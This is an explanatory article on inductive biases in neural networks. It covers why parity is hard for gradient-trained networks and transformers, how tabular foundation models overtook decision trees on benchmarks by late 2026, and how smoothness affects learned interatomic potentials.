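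Elimination also fails if some labels are wrong, because a single false equation can make the whole solution wrong. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for learning noisy parities, and several cryptographic schemes rely on this assumption. Noise makes less difference for networks. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that even noise-free parities are believed to be hard for gradient-based learners when the data contain only inputs and final answers.

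Furman and colleagues show that local minima, points from which every small step leads uphill, need not be what stops gradient descent from learning parity. They studied tree tensor networks, in which small tables of numbers act like logic gates and feed their outputs to one another along a tree. These networks can represent parities and are just as hard to train on them. Yet a theorem that Furman and colleagues checked with the proof assistant Lean rules out bad local minima, provided that the weights are as small as possible for the function they compute.

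The difficulty can come from flat regions instead. If every entry in every table is ½, the output is the same for all strings. Furman and colleagues proved that when the target is the parity of all n bits, moving a small distance δ away from this point lowers the loss by at most a constant times

δ^(n/2 + 1)

With 32 bits and δ = 0.1, this is 10⁻¹⁷ times the constant. A descent direction exists, but the loss is almost flat along it near this point.

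### When only a few bits count

If the hidden subset has only k bits out of n, there are far fewer candidates. For three bits out of 50 there are 19,600, and 20 random examples usually rule out all but the right one. A learner that can use only averages still needs on the order of n^k queries, or 125,000 here, which is quite feasible but many more than the 20 examples.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary training comes fairly close to this limit. They tested strings of n = 10, 20 and 30 bits, with k = 2, 3 or 4 of the bits relevant, on many kinds of network, from standard ReLU networks to single units with a wave-shaped response. Given a suitable step size, every combination succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent that was proportional to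 k but rose for longer strings.

Accuracy stayed at chance for most of training and then rose abruptly. The evidence is against the explanation that training searched at random until it happened on a solution. A random search would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million runs did. Runs that began from the same weights also took similar times, even when the examples differed.

Barak and colleagues explain the delay with a small bias in the gradient. Consider a single ReLU unit with five inputs, all of whose weights start at 1, when the label is x₁x₂. In a simple version of the loss, the slope for weight i is, apart from its sign, the average of

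x₁x₂·xᵢ·(1 if the unit is on, 0 if it is off)

For i = 1, the two copies of x₁ cancel and leave only x₂. For i = 3, the product is x₁x₂x₃. The unit is on when the majority of the inputs are +1, and the majority correlates more strongly with one bit than with a product of three. The slope therefore has size 3/16 for the two relevant weights and 1/16 for the other three. This difference in the gradient identifies the relevant bits, even though a single ReLU cannot compute their parity.

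This gap shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2) as the problem grows, so detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. Gradient descent amplifies the relevant weights a little at each step before accuracy improves. Barak and colleagues tracked how far the weights had moved from their starting values and saw steady progress while accuracy was flat. They also proved that an idealized network's error stays at or above 49% for nearly all the time before it succeeds.

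The proof for ordinary ReLU networks requires special starting weights and batches of about n^k examples. In the experiments, training often worked with one example at a time, so the theory explains only part of the success. The networks in these experiments must have learned new internal features, because a network using the previous section's fixed kernel would need on the order of n^k weights to fit every such parity, and many of the successful networks were far smaller.

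When k grows in proportion to n, n^k becomes exponential in n. For example, there are 155 million ways to choose 15 bits out of 30. Success with four relevant bits is therefore consistent with failure on random subsets of 30 bits.

### Parity in a single forward pass

If the parity depends on every bit and the network's designer knows this, there is no need to search for the relevant bits. A small ReLU network can then compute the parity of strings of a fixed length. The task is harder for a transformer if the same weights must work for every length.

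Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity. Each attention head in the layer outputs a weighted average over the positions, which is a ratio of two linear functions of the bits. The rest of the layer has a fixed size, so the answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of limited degree. By a 2014 theorem of Daniel Kane, few single-bit flips change such a sign. The average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer can therefore grow only about as fast as √n, up to logarithmic factors, while parity has average sensitivity n. The bound is nearly tight, because one layer can compute majority, whose average sensitivity grows as √n.

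Two layers are enough in principle, but the earlier two-layer designs relied on unusual components, such as position codes that change with the length of the input. Kozachinskiy and colleagues built a four-layer transformer from more standard parts. In outline, it counts the ones in the string, attends to the position with that number, and checks whether that position is odd or even. If the string contains six ones, it attends to position 6. The design splits long strings into several interleaved parts to keep each count small enough for this to work.

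The construction requires great precision because one component of the position code is the tenth power of the position, which reaches 10²⁰ at position 100. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but it gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find them.

There is better evidence that training can reach a single-pass solution indirectly. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity from examples with written steps and, after training gradually removes those steps, output the answer directly. This is consistent with the impossibility proof, which concerns a transformer of fixed size that must handle every length. It also shows that training without written steps can fail even when another training method could produce a network that answers in one pass.

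### Why sensitive transformers are brittle

Attention computes averages, and in an average over 1,000 positions, flipping one bit usually changes the result by about 0.001. To compute parity, a transformer must reverse its answer in response to that change. It can enlarge the change with layer normalization, a common component that rescales each internal vector to a standard size. If the numbers in the vector are nearly equal, rescaling divides by a very small number and magnifies their differences.

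Hahn and Rofin proved that a sensitive transformer must have large weights, strong magnification or both. For parity, the combination has to grow roughly as √n, up to a logarithmic factor. For majority and the first-bit rule, it need not grow on average. Older bounds on the influence of a single bit had suggested that even the first-bit rule should be hard, but transformers learn it well.

Their main theorem concerns what happens when someone changes all the weights slightly, in a random direction. For a transformer that outputs +1 or −1 and is much wider than it is deep, the mean squared change in the output on very long strings is at least about

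(average sensitivity)/n

For parity, the ratio is 1, which is the mean squared error of a model that always outputs 0. A change to the weights, however small, destroys the solution once the strings are long enough. For majority, the ratio falls toward zero as the strings get longer, so the theorem does not predict the same failure.

The weights that compute parity thus lie in a very narrow minimum of the loss. Gradient descent can easily miss it, and weights that are slightly off may work on short strings but fail on long ones. This also explains why transformers with random weights rarely have high sensitivity, since highly sensitive functions take up little of the space of possible weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends this idea by relating higher-degree functions to larger weights and a more sharply curved loss.

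Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much random changes to the weights altered the output. For parity, the effect increased steadily with length. For three other functions (majority, the first bit, and the mean of the bits), it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly increased. In successful runs on 25-bit parity, the solution became much more fragile to weight changes just as the loss suddenly dropped. When the transformer wrote out intermediate steps, each of which has low sensitivity, fragility stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

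The theorem has limits that matter in practice. It describes infinitely long strings and gives no threshold for a particular length. It covers transformers in which every position can attend to every other, while most language models let each position attend only to earlier ones. It also describes only the shape of the loss, and it is plausible but unproved that the narrowness of the pit makes gradient descent fail.

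### Recurrent networks have the opposite problem

A recurrent network reads the string one bit at a time and carries an internal state forward. It can compute parity by storing whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd and switching that state whenever it reads a 1. The same small step works at every position, so no step has to process the whole string.

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on strings of 40 bits with 30,000 training examples. On the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs succeeded with many different settings, while transformers struggled even to fit the training data. On the parity of four hidden bits out of 40, transformers learned the rule, in some cases from only 2,500 examples, but LSTMs fitted all the training examples and were hardly better than chance on new ones.

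The transformers failed to train on full parity, and the LSTMs failed to generalize on the sparse version. A rule that depends on four bits has a sensitivity of only 4, which suits a learner biased toward low sensitivity. Transformers learned the sparse version even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. However, Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that this bias does not by itself explain the success, and that transformers also had trouble when five of 100 bits were relevant.

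Transformers showed a preference for low-sensitivity functions both before and after training. They had lower sensitivity than LSTMs when their weights were random, and also after being trained to fit random labels on 1,000 strings. On two datasets of movie reviews, though, trained transformers were not consistently less sensitive than LSTMs. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compared transformers with plain feed-forward networks on noisy parities and found that the preference both helps and hurts transformers. They learn very well from noisy data, but they often fail to fit certain complex features when the data also contain a shortcut.

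Sensitivity does not account for every similar failure. In the path-star task, a graph has several arms leading out from one starting point. A language model receives the shuffled connections and the end of one arm, and has to write out that arm from the start. It has to choose between arms only at the first step, and with standard training, models do no better than chance there. The task can encode parity, so it is at least as hard as parity. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) tested whether sensitivity causes this failure and found little support for that explanation.

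Feedback that broke the task into smaller ones helped. During normal training, the model is given the correct previous step and can look up the next connection, so it doesn't learn to trace the arm back from its end. When Frydenlund hid some of the earlier steps, the model had to carry out parts of that search, and it then learned the whole task on small graphs. Similarly, in the picture experiment, labels for the individual slopes made the parity of three pictures learnable.

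### The simplest rule that fits

A network that fits all its training strings still has to choose an output for the others. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, left out a whole category of strings to see what networks do there. Suppose that the target is the product x₀x₁ and that both bits are never −1 together in the training data. On the remaining three combinations, the product equals

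x₀ + x₁ − 1

which has degree 1 instead of 2. Transformers learned a function very close to this one. For the missing combination it gives −3, but the right answer is 1.

The same happens with a majority vote among three people if the training data contain no case where the first two both vote against. A rule of degree 2 fits every vote in the data, while the true majority has degree 3. If the first two then both vote against and the third votes in favor, the simpler rule wrongly gives a result in favor.

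Abbe and colleagues define the minimum-degree interpolator as the function that fits the training data with the least weight on high-degree products. They proved that training finds this function, or comes close to it, in some simplified models, such as wide networks in which only the last layer learns. For transformers, the evidence is experimental. Ordinary feed-forward networks showed a weaker preference for the minimum-degree interpolator, and very large step sizes also weakened the preference.

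This preference can prevent a network from extending parity to new cases. Suppose that all the training strings contain at most one 1, which is −1 in the product notation. On these strings, the parity of n bits equals

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)

For a string with m ones, this formula gives 1 − 2m. It is right for m = 0 and m = 1 but gives −3 for m = 2, where the answer should be 1, and −29 for 15 ones. Allowing more ones in the training strings does not remove the problem, because a function of degree r or less can always fit strings with at most r ones perfectly. For the parity of 15 bits and r = 6, Abbe and colleagues' bound puts the mean squared error of the minimum-degree function above nine million.

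This matters beyond parity. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) points out that the inputs in any discrete training set have a maximum length. Longer inputs are always unseen, however densely the data cover the shorter ones. The minimum-degree results do not cover every such case, but they show how a network can fit all its training data and still learn a rule that fails on longer inputs.

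### What makes a parity learnable

The hardness proofs depend on the subset being hidden and chosen at random. If the subset is fixed and known in advance, a designer can build it into the network or choose starting weights that favor it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this point with the example of a suitable LSTM that learns the parity of all the bits. That LSTM would also fail on a hidden random subset of 100 bits if it learned by gradient descent from final answers alone.

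The proofs also assume that every string is equally likely. If each bit is instead 1 only 5% of the time and ten bits count, the average product of the label and a single bit, in the ±1 notation, is about 0.39 for the bits that count and 0.31 for the others. Individual bits then carry information about which bits count, and gradient descent can use it. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can learn parities efficiently from various kinds of uneven data.

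Abbe and colleagues turn this into a training method. They start with strings that contain few ones and gradually allow more ones, so the network can identify the relevant bits while the problem still resembles a low-degree one. On products of several bits, this method was more efficient than training on all the strings from the start.

Practical tasks tend to be far less sensitive than parity. Whether a movie review is positive often depends on a few words, so changing most of the others makes no difference. Bhattamishra and colleagues gave such reviews random labels, so that about half of all small changes to a review would change its label. The models could still fit the data, but they took much longer than with the true labels, which they fit in a few passes through the data.

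## Tabular data: neural networks against decision trees

A bank's loan records form a table, with one row per applicant and columns such as age, income and occupation. The rule that links these columns to defaults is probably far less sensitive than parity. Yet for years, neural networks made less accurate predictions from such tables than decision trees, a much older method. By late 2026, neural networks had become the more accurate of the two. Both the older and newer networks compute largely continuous functions, so this reversal helps separate the effect of continuity from that of training.

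### Boxes with constant predictions

A decision tree splits the rows on one column at a time. It might first split them at an income of 30,000, then split the lower group at age 25. Each split is at right angles to one column's axis, so the splits divide the space of possible rows into boxes. For each box, the tree predicts the average of the training answers there. To choose a split, the training procedure tries every column and threshold and keeps the pair that reduces the error most.

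If loan defaults jump at an income of 30,000, a tree can capture the jump with a single cut, while a network has to learn a steep ramp, which is harder. The network has the advantage on a rule such as "income exceeds debt". The boundary is then a diagonal line, which a weighted sum of the two columns describes exactly, while a tree can only approximate it with a staircase of horizontal and vertical cuts.

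A single tree is crude, so practitioners combine many. In boosting, each new tree is fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose the correct values for people aged 20, 30, 40 and 50 are 1, 1, 5 and 9. The best single cut is at age 35, with predictions of 1 below it and 7 above it, which leaves errors of 0, 0, −2 and 2. A second tree fits these errors by cutting at 45, adding −0.67 to the predictions below that age and 2 to those above it. The total squared error falls from 8 to 2.7, and the sum of the two trees is still constant between cuts. Programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost add hundreds or thousands of trees in this way. A random forest instead averages many trees, each grown on a random sample of the rows.

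In *TabFM*, Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026) attribute the success of trees to how well such cuts handle mixed column types, missing entries and irregular scales. For example, replacing income with its logarithm leaves the order of the rows unchanged, so a tree can form the same groups. Trees have weaknesses too. If the answer is the parity of two random bits, cutting on either bit alone leaves both groups evenly mixed, so no first cut reduces the error.

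### The comparison of 2022

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared three tree methods with four kinds of network on 45 datasets. They left out images, time series, very small tables and targets that follow exactly from the columns, as in card games. They cut large training sets to 10,000 rows and ran each method about 400 times per dataset to find good settings.

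The trees outperformed the networks however much tuning the networks received. Categorical columns, such as occupation, widened the gap, but most of it remained on tables with only numbers. The gap usually narrowed on the few datasets large enough for 50,000 training rows. To find the causes, Grinsztajn and colleagues altered the data in three ways and measured how the gap changed.

One experiment smoothed the training answers by replacing each with a weighted average of the answers in nearby rows, but left the test answers alone. The smoothing removed fine irregularities that a model could otherwise have learned. Even light smoothing clearly reduced the accuracy of the trees, while that of the networks hardly changed. The trees had evidently been using fine detail that the networks had not learned, as one would expect from spectral bias. The experiment used only the five most important columns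 of each dataset because averaging over neighbors works poorly in many dimensions.

On a dataset of electricity prices, a random forest with default settings reached 85% accuracy from two columns, and a plain network reached 80%. The forest had learned narrow, irregular bands along the date column. Grinsztajn and colleagues found it hard, but not impossible, to find settings with which a network learned such patterns, so the network's failure was mainly a failure of training. The random choice of test rows may also have favored the forest, because it put test dates between training dates, where irregular bands are useful. Those bands may not help to predict the following year.

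Many columns in the real datasets contributed little. Removing the less important half hardly reduced the accuracy of boosted trees, and it narrowed the gap between plain networks and the other methods. Adding columns of random noise widened that gap. A transformer that first converts each column into its own embedding was less affected by the noise.

Randomly rotating a table replaces its columns with weighted sums of them. Rotating age and weight by 45 degrees gives the columns u = (age + weight)/√2 and v = (age − weight)/√2. The rule "age is above 40" becomes u + v > 56.6. A tree splits on one column at a time, so it now needs a staircase of cuts to approximate a rule that used to take one. A plain network begins by computing weighted sums of the columns, and its random starting weights are usually equally likely to point in any direction, so rotation makes no difference to it. After rotation,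 the networks beat the trees, and the plain networks beat the transformer.

The rotation result also shows that the trees' advantage depended on the irregularities lining up with individual columns. Rotating a table preserves the distances between its rows, so the target was as irregular after the rotation as before, but the trees no longer won.

Rotation also helps explain why useless columns do damage. In 2004 Andrew Ng proved that any learner unaffected by rotation needs, in the worst case, a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. Such a learner makes no use of the fact that age and weight are separate quantities, so it has to search all possible mixtures of columns for the relevant directions. Excessive smoothness was therefore one of three causes, and the other two came from treating the columns as interchangeable directions in space.

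Measuring how irregular a table is may not be a reliable way to choose between a neural network and decision trees. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) looked for properties that could guide this choice, using the 51 datasets of TabArena, a public benchmark. They tested hundreds, including size, missing values and statistical summaries of the columns. After they corrected for the number of tests, no property was reliably associated with the performance gap between networks and trees. However, 51 datasets may be too few to reveal a pattern.

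### Networks that read a whole table

The networks that overtook trees are tabular foundation models. Their developers train them mostly on artificial tables, then apply them to new tables without further training. TabPFN, first released in 2022, introduced the approach for tables of up to 1,000 rows. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report from the company Prior Labs, extends it to a million rows.

A program generates each artificial table from a random diagram of causes and effects. It computes each quantity from its causes, using a random function and some noise, then picks some quantities as columns and one as the target. The transformer receives most of the rows with their targets and predicts the targets for the rest. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the correct targets more probable, and the process repeats with a new table. After training, the weights stay fixed. The user supplies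 the labeled rows of a real table as context, and the network predicts the targets for the other rows in a single forward pass.

If D stands for the labeled rows and φ for one possible way of generating a table, this training pushes the network toward the prediction

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ)·p(φ | D) dφ

The ideal prediction averages over all the ways of generating a table, weighting each by its probability given the labeled rows. Suppose the artificial tables contain only steps and gradual slopes, in equal numbers, and the labeled rows are nine times as likely under a particular step as under a particular slope. The ideal prediction then gives the step a weight of 90% and the slope 10%. The designers can therefore change the network's inductive bias by changing the range of artificial tables. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report from the company Neuralk-AI, notes that such a network works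 well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles the artificial ones.

TabPFN-3 first relates the values within each column, then combines the cells of each row into one vector, and finally compares each new row with the labeled rows. For classification, it outputs an average of their labels, weighted by how closely the new row's vector matches each labeled row's vector. If the three closest rows have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the labels "yes", "yes" and "no", the network gives "yes" a probability of 90%.

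TabPFN-3 resembles kernel regression, but its averaging weights depend on the known answers as well as on the positions of the rows, because it adds those answers to the labeled rows at the start. It can therefore give less weight to a nearby row on the far side of a jump, so the limit that Imaizumi and Fukumizu proved for kernel methods at jumps does not apply to it.

### The standings in late 2026

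TabArena ranks methods by Elo ratings, as in chess. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000, and a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about three comparisons in four. In May 2026 *TabPFN-3* reported that one forward pass beat tuned and ensembled versions of CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost in more than 80% of comparisons. ("Ensembled" means that the prediction combines several tuned versions of a method.) Other developers overtook it within months. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the October leaderboard, which had 99 entries:

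| Rank | Entry | Type | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 1,957 |
| 2 | LimiX-2 | foundation model | 1,948 |
| 4 | TabPFN-3.5 | foundation model | 1,859 |
| 6 | TabFM | foundation model | 1,781 |
| 12 | TabPFN-3 | foundation model | 1,626 |
| 21 | RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | network trained on each table | 1,476 |
| 25 | LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | boosted trees | 1,410 |

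Foundation models held the first 20 places. The order at the top is uncertain because the error margins there are around 100 points, but the lead of about 550 points over the best trees is clear and corresponds to winning about 96% of comparisons. By mid-November, with 109 entries, LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular were still ahead of Neuralk-AI's Seldon, which came fourth with 1,904 points. A version of Seldon with only 27 million weights came seventh.

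### What the artificial tables contain

Designers deliberately put jumps and thresholds into the artificial tables used for training. According to *Seldon TFM family*, the functions that generate these tables for TabICL, an earlier model, include ensembles of decision trees. These ensembles produce targets that are constant within boxes, which boosted trees fit well. Seldon's tables mix linear, smooth and piecewise-constant functions.

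TabPFN-2.5, a predecessor of TabPFN-3, did well on wave-shaped data in general but struggled with rapid oscillations. *TabPFN-3* improves the wave functions in the artificial tables and reports strong performance at all frequencies. It also adds tables with spatial patterns, tables that change over time, and tasks in which the test rows lie outside the range of the training rows. The network was also redesigned, so comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of the new data.

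In a cleaner experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained TabICLv2, an existing foundation model, on improved artificial tables without changing its architecture. Its rating on TabArena's 13 regression datasets, where the target is a number, rose by 228 points, from 1,688 to 1,916. On the 38 classification datasets, it rose by only 12. When they also changed the architecture, the regression rating rose by a further 108 points and the classification rating by 64.

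Cheng and colleagues made the artificial data for regression smoother by switching off a step in TabICLv2's generator that sometimes warped the target after computing it, adding artificial irregularities. They also drew the generating functions from richer families, so how much of the gain came from smoother targets is unknown. But at least on these regression tables, performance improved greatly even with a source of roughness removed. Artificial data evidently need the right mixture of functions rather than ever more irregular ones.

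Neuralk-AI tested ten foundation models on artificial problems, two of which resemble the failures described in earlier sections. The researchers flipped 5% of the labels in those two, so even a perfect model would score about 95%.

| Model | Sign of sin(50x) | Parity of 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| Seldon | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| Xiaomi-TabLDM | 59.8% | 95.4% |
| TabICLv2 | 50.0% | at most 63.3% |

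Of the other models, TabFM reached 93.8% on parity and Kumo-Tabular 67.4%. Kumo-Tabular is about the same size as Seldon and has a similar architecture, so the difference in their scores must come from the training data or finer design details. A network could succeed on this parity test without learning the rule, by looking up matching rows and returning their most common label. Eight bits have only 256 combinations, and each test provided 1,600 labeled rows, so each combination appeared about six times on average. With 30 bits, almost every row would be new, so lookup would rarely work.

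Other evidence suggests that these networks work partly by looking up similar rows. In *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on a single real table, in which each row held the pixel values of a handwritten digit. The transformer then predicted California house prices well. Another transformer, trained only on a table about colleges, nearly matched a random forest on two large collections of datasets. A table of digits contains nothing like a housing market, so Shaheen and colleagues doubt that the average over generating processes fully explains such models. They argue that the networks learn the general skill of finding relevant labeled rows and combining their answers.

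The number of different prediction tasks mattered most in these experiments. Each choice of a target column and input columns counts as one task, even if they all come from the same table. With five tasks, the networks did barely better than chance on new tables, but with tens of thousands they did well.

### Function class or training?

Transformers are continuous too, and they no longer lose to trees, so continuity was not the obstacle. RealMLP is further evidence of this. It is a plain layered network that gradient descent trains from scratch on each table, much like the networks that lost in 2022, yet its tuned and ensembled version now rates slightly above the best boosted trees on TabArena. Their margins of error just touch, and TabArena uses different datasets and procedures from the 2022 benchmark, so the safe conclusion is that the two are about equal. Better training recipes seem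 to have closed most of the old gap without changing the basic kind of function the networks compute.

Foundation models go further by finishing gradient descent before they see the table in question, so their weights do not change when they read it. An ordinary network has to learn each jump in the target from scratch, against its spectral bias, while a foundation model has already trained on as many jumps and oscillations as its designers chose to include. The bias can survive this training, though. TabPFN-2.5 had trouble with fast oscillations, and TabICLv2 did no better than chance on the sign of sin(50x).

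The new models' performance depends on their architecture as well as their training data. They process columns separately before mixing them, so they are not rotation-invariant, which removes one of the handicaps that Grinsztajn and colleagues identified. Many also encode each number as a set of waves. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, architectural changes accounted for most of the improvement in classification. Useless columns still hurt some designs. When Herre and colleagues added hundreds of independent noise columns to a task with three informative ones, TabICLv2 lost much more accuracy than TabPFN-2.6 did.

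The bias that hurt neural networks on tabular data therefore came from particular architectures and training methods. The older networks could represent a steep but continuous function, though training seldom produced one.

### New hospitals and later dates

TabArena chooses its test rows at random, so they resemble the training rows. In practice, a model may have to predict next year's loans or the outcomes of patients at a hospital that supplied no training data. A tree tends to predict poorly when the new values lie outside the training range. In the earlier example of x² with data up to x = 3, it predicts at most 9 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100. TabPFN-3's training includes artificial tasks with test rows outside the training range, which are meant to teach it to continue such trends. Its developers show a simple example in which it does.

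*Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes tests on later dates and on unseen groups, such as new hospitals. The three foundation models in the June comparison did best on small tables and on randomly chosen test rows. They were competitive on later dates when the table had at most 100,000 rows. Trees and conventional networks still did better on unseen groups and on larger tables.

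By September, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that its model had narrowed these gaps and, on tables of up to 100,000 rows, matched the best conventional methods for later dates and unseen groups. Plain networks, tuned and ensembled, still gave the best results overall on groups, later dates and large tables. This is a large change from 2022, and it is consistent with the doubt about the electricity data, since irregular detail along a date column may help to fill in missing days but be of little use for predicting later ones.

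Foundation models also lead BeyondArena's combined ranking. In October, Kumo-Tabular had 1,429 points, compared with 1,225 for RealMLP and 1,150 for LightGBM. But 103 of the 142 datasets use randomly chosen test rows, so the combined score is weak evidence of how models perform when conditions change.

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, measured how much accuracy nine foundation models lose when conditions change. Their score was the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and the reported losses range from 0.003 to 0.060. The loss was small when the models used labeled rows from other regions to predict whether people in the southern United States had voted. The loss was largest when the models predicted high blood lead levels in children whose households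 had a different level of poverty from those in the labeled rows.

Models that did better under familiar conditions generally also did better under the new ones, but none was immune to the change. Loza and colleagues tested no trees on the same data, so we can't tell from their results whether neural networks or trees are more robust. Their comparison of real and artificial training data is unreliable because they count TabFM and TabPFN-3 as trained on real tables, while the developers of both report using only artificial ones.

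## Physical prediction: smooth fields, shocks and contact

Physical laws often guarantee that a small change in the input has only a small effect, whereas similar rows in a table of loan records may have very different outcomes. If one atom moves by a thousandth of its width, for example, the energy of the molecule around it barely changes. But air pressure jumps at a shock wave, and a falling die changes direction almost instantly when it hits the table. When a network does badly on such problems, possible causes include the jump itself, too few examples near it, and a loss that is lower for a wrong answer.

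### Energies of atoms

An interatomic potential gives the energy of a set of atoms from their positions and elements. The slope of the energy gives the forces, which push each atom in the direction that lowers the energy. The reference values usually come from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. A learned potential sums one contribution per atom, which depends mainly on the atom's neighbors, so its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of atoms.

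Matbench Discovery, a public benchmark, tests whether a potential can pick out the stable crystals among about 250,000 hypothetical ones. Its F1 score combines the share of stable crystals found with the share of "stable" predictions that are right, and a perfect score is 1. *ILMlip* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) reports that the best score rose from 0.57 to 0.94 in about three years. Most of that gain had come by February 2025, when *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (Fu, Wood and colleagues, 2025) reached 0.925. The leader in November 2026 had 0.935. Over the same period, the best models' error in predicting how well crystals conduct heat fell from 0.17 to 0.08, on a scale where 0 is perfect.

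On OMat24, a collection of 118 million DFT calculations, the largest model in *DPA4* (2026) has an average energy error of 9.4 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom, while the thermal energy scale at room temperature is about 26 meV. Even very small networks do well. Hänseroth and Dreßler's smallest network has 140,000 weights, covers most of the periodic table and scores 0.75.

### Why simulation needs a smooth energy

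A molecular dynamics simulation computes the forces, moves the atoms for about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) and repeats this up to millions of times. In an isolated system, the total energy should stay constant. For the usual simulation method, Fu and colleagues cite a bound on how far it can drift:

C·Δt² + C_N·Δt^N·T

Here Δt is the time step, T is the length of the simulation, N is the number of derivatives of the energy that are continuous and bounded, and C_N is a constant that depends on how large the derivatives are. Only the second term grows with time. If Δt is 0.1 in suitable units, the factor Δt^N is 0.01 for N = 2 and one millionth for N = 6. So this application needs smoothness in the strict sense, and a plain ReLU network is a poor choice because its slope jumps at every crease.

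Small jumps in a potential's energy can barely change its average test error. To save computation, some potentials consider only a fixed number of each atom's nearest neighbors. When two atoms are equally far away and only one fits within the limit, a tiny movement changes which one is included, and the energy jumps. Fu and colleagues added such a limit to their model, and its average force error on one dataset rose from 43.96 to 44.11 meV per ångström (10⁻¹⁰ meters), but simulations no longer conserved energy. They also tried predicting the forces directly instead of calculating them from the slope of the energy. The force error fell slightly, to 43.62, but the energy drifted badly.

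The same difference appears on Matbench Discovery. *DPA4* lists models that all learned from one dataset:

| Model | Source of the forces | F1 (higher is better) | Heat-conduction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORB v2 | predicted directly | 0.765 | 1.726 |
| eqV2 S | predicted directly | 0.815 | 1.676 |
| CHGNet | slope of the energy | 0.613 | 1.717 |
| MACE-MP-0 | slope of the energy | 0.669 | 0.682 |
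| eSEN-30M | slope of the energy | 0.831 | 0.340 |
| DPA4-Pro | slope of the energy | 0.865 | 0.227 |

Heat conduction depends on the second and third derivatives of the energy. The two direct-force models rank crystals better than MACE-MP-0 but predict heat conduction far worse. CHGNet takes its forces from the slope of the energy and still predicts heat conduction poorly, so taking forces this way is not sufficient.

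A smooth target does not guarantee a smooth fit where data are sparse. In *From Evaluation to Design*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) stretched and compressed single bonds in 485 molecules, well outside their usual range of lengths. The true energy varies smoothly as a bond's length changes. When they enlarged their network from 3.8 million to 60 million weights, its force error on ordinary test molecules fell from 6.63 to 3.02 meV per ångström, but its roughness along the stretched and compressed bonds rose from 80 to 97 on their scale. They then made the network respond less sharply to changes in distance and softened its attention. Roughness fell to 43, the force error stayed about the same and the energy error rose slightly. In simulations at 2,000 kelvin, sudden jumps in temperature shrank from about 9,700 degrees to 490 on average, but the improvement was much smaller at 3,000 and 5,000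 kelvin.

### Energy surfaces that are too flat

Near a stable arrangement, the energy is shaped like a bowl, and its curvature determines how fast the atoms vibrate. If a model's curvature is 20% too low, its forces are 20% too low and its vibration frequencies about 11% too low. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (Deng, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reported such errors in three widely used potentials. The predicted highest vibration frequency was too low in more than 90% of 229 materials, and the predicted forces were too weak in more than 90% of 1,000 compounds.

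The training data explain much of the problem, though an inductive bias toward gradual variation could also produce such flat surfaces. Most of the training examples came from calculations that let atoms settle into a stable arrangement, so they lay near an energy minimum. For one compound, the predicted forces averaged 86% of the correct strength. Deng and colleagues raised this to 97% by multiplying the model's energy by a single constant, fitted to one additional arrangement of the atoms. One constant could not have corrected so much if the network had been missing fine detail. Model size may also matter, since MACE-MP-0 was less affected than CHGNet, which learned from the same data but has a tenth as many weights.

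*Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (2024) reports that adding arrangements far from equilibrium to the training data reduces the softening, and Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FACTO*, say that their largest model nearly eliminates it for forces. *PFT* (2026) trains on the curvature itself. According to the leaderboard in *DPA4*, this reduced the heat-conduction error of a small network called Nequix from 0.446 to 0.307 and hardly changed its F1 score. The network could already represent better curvature, but the earlier training examples had not constrained the curvature enough.

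Some curvature errors are harder to correct because the sign is wrong, and multiplying by a positive constant cannot change it. *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Liu, Wang and Shen, 2026) examines directions in which potentials predict a ridge (negative curvature) where DFT has a valley. In a compound of lithium, germanium and sulfur, all three potentials tested had two stable arrangements where DFT has one. Agreement between models gave little protection against false ridges. When two models predicted a valley and the third a ridge, the majority matched DFT in 55 of 57 cases, but when two predicted a ridge and the third a valley, the majority matched DFT in only 5 of 56.

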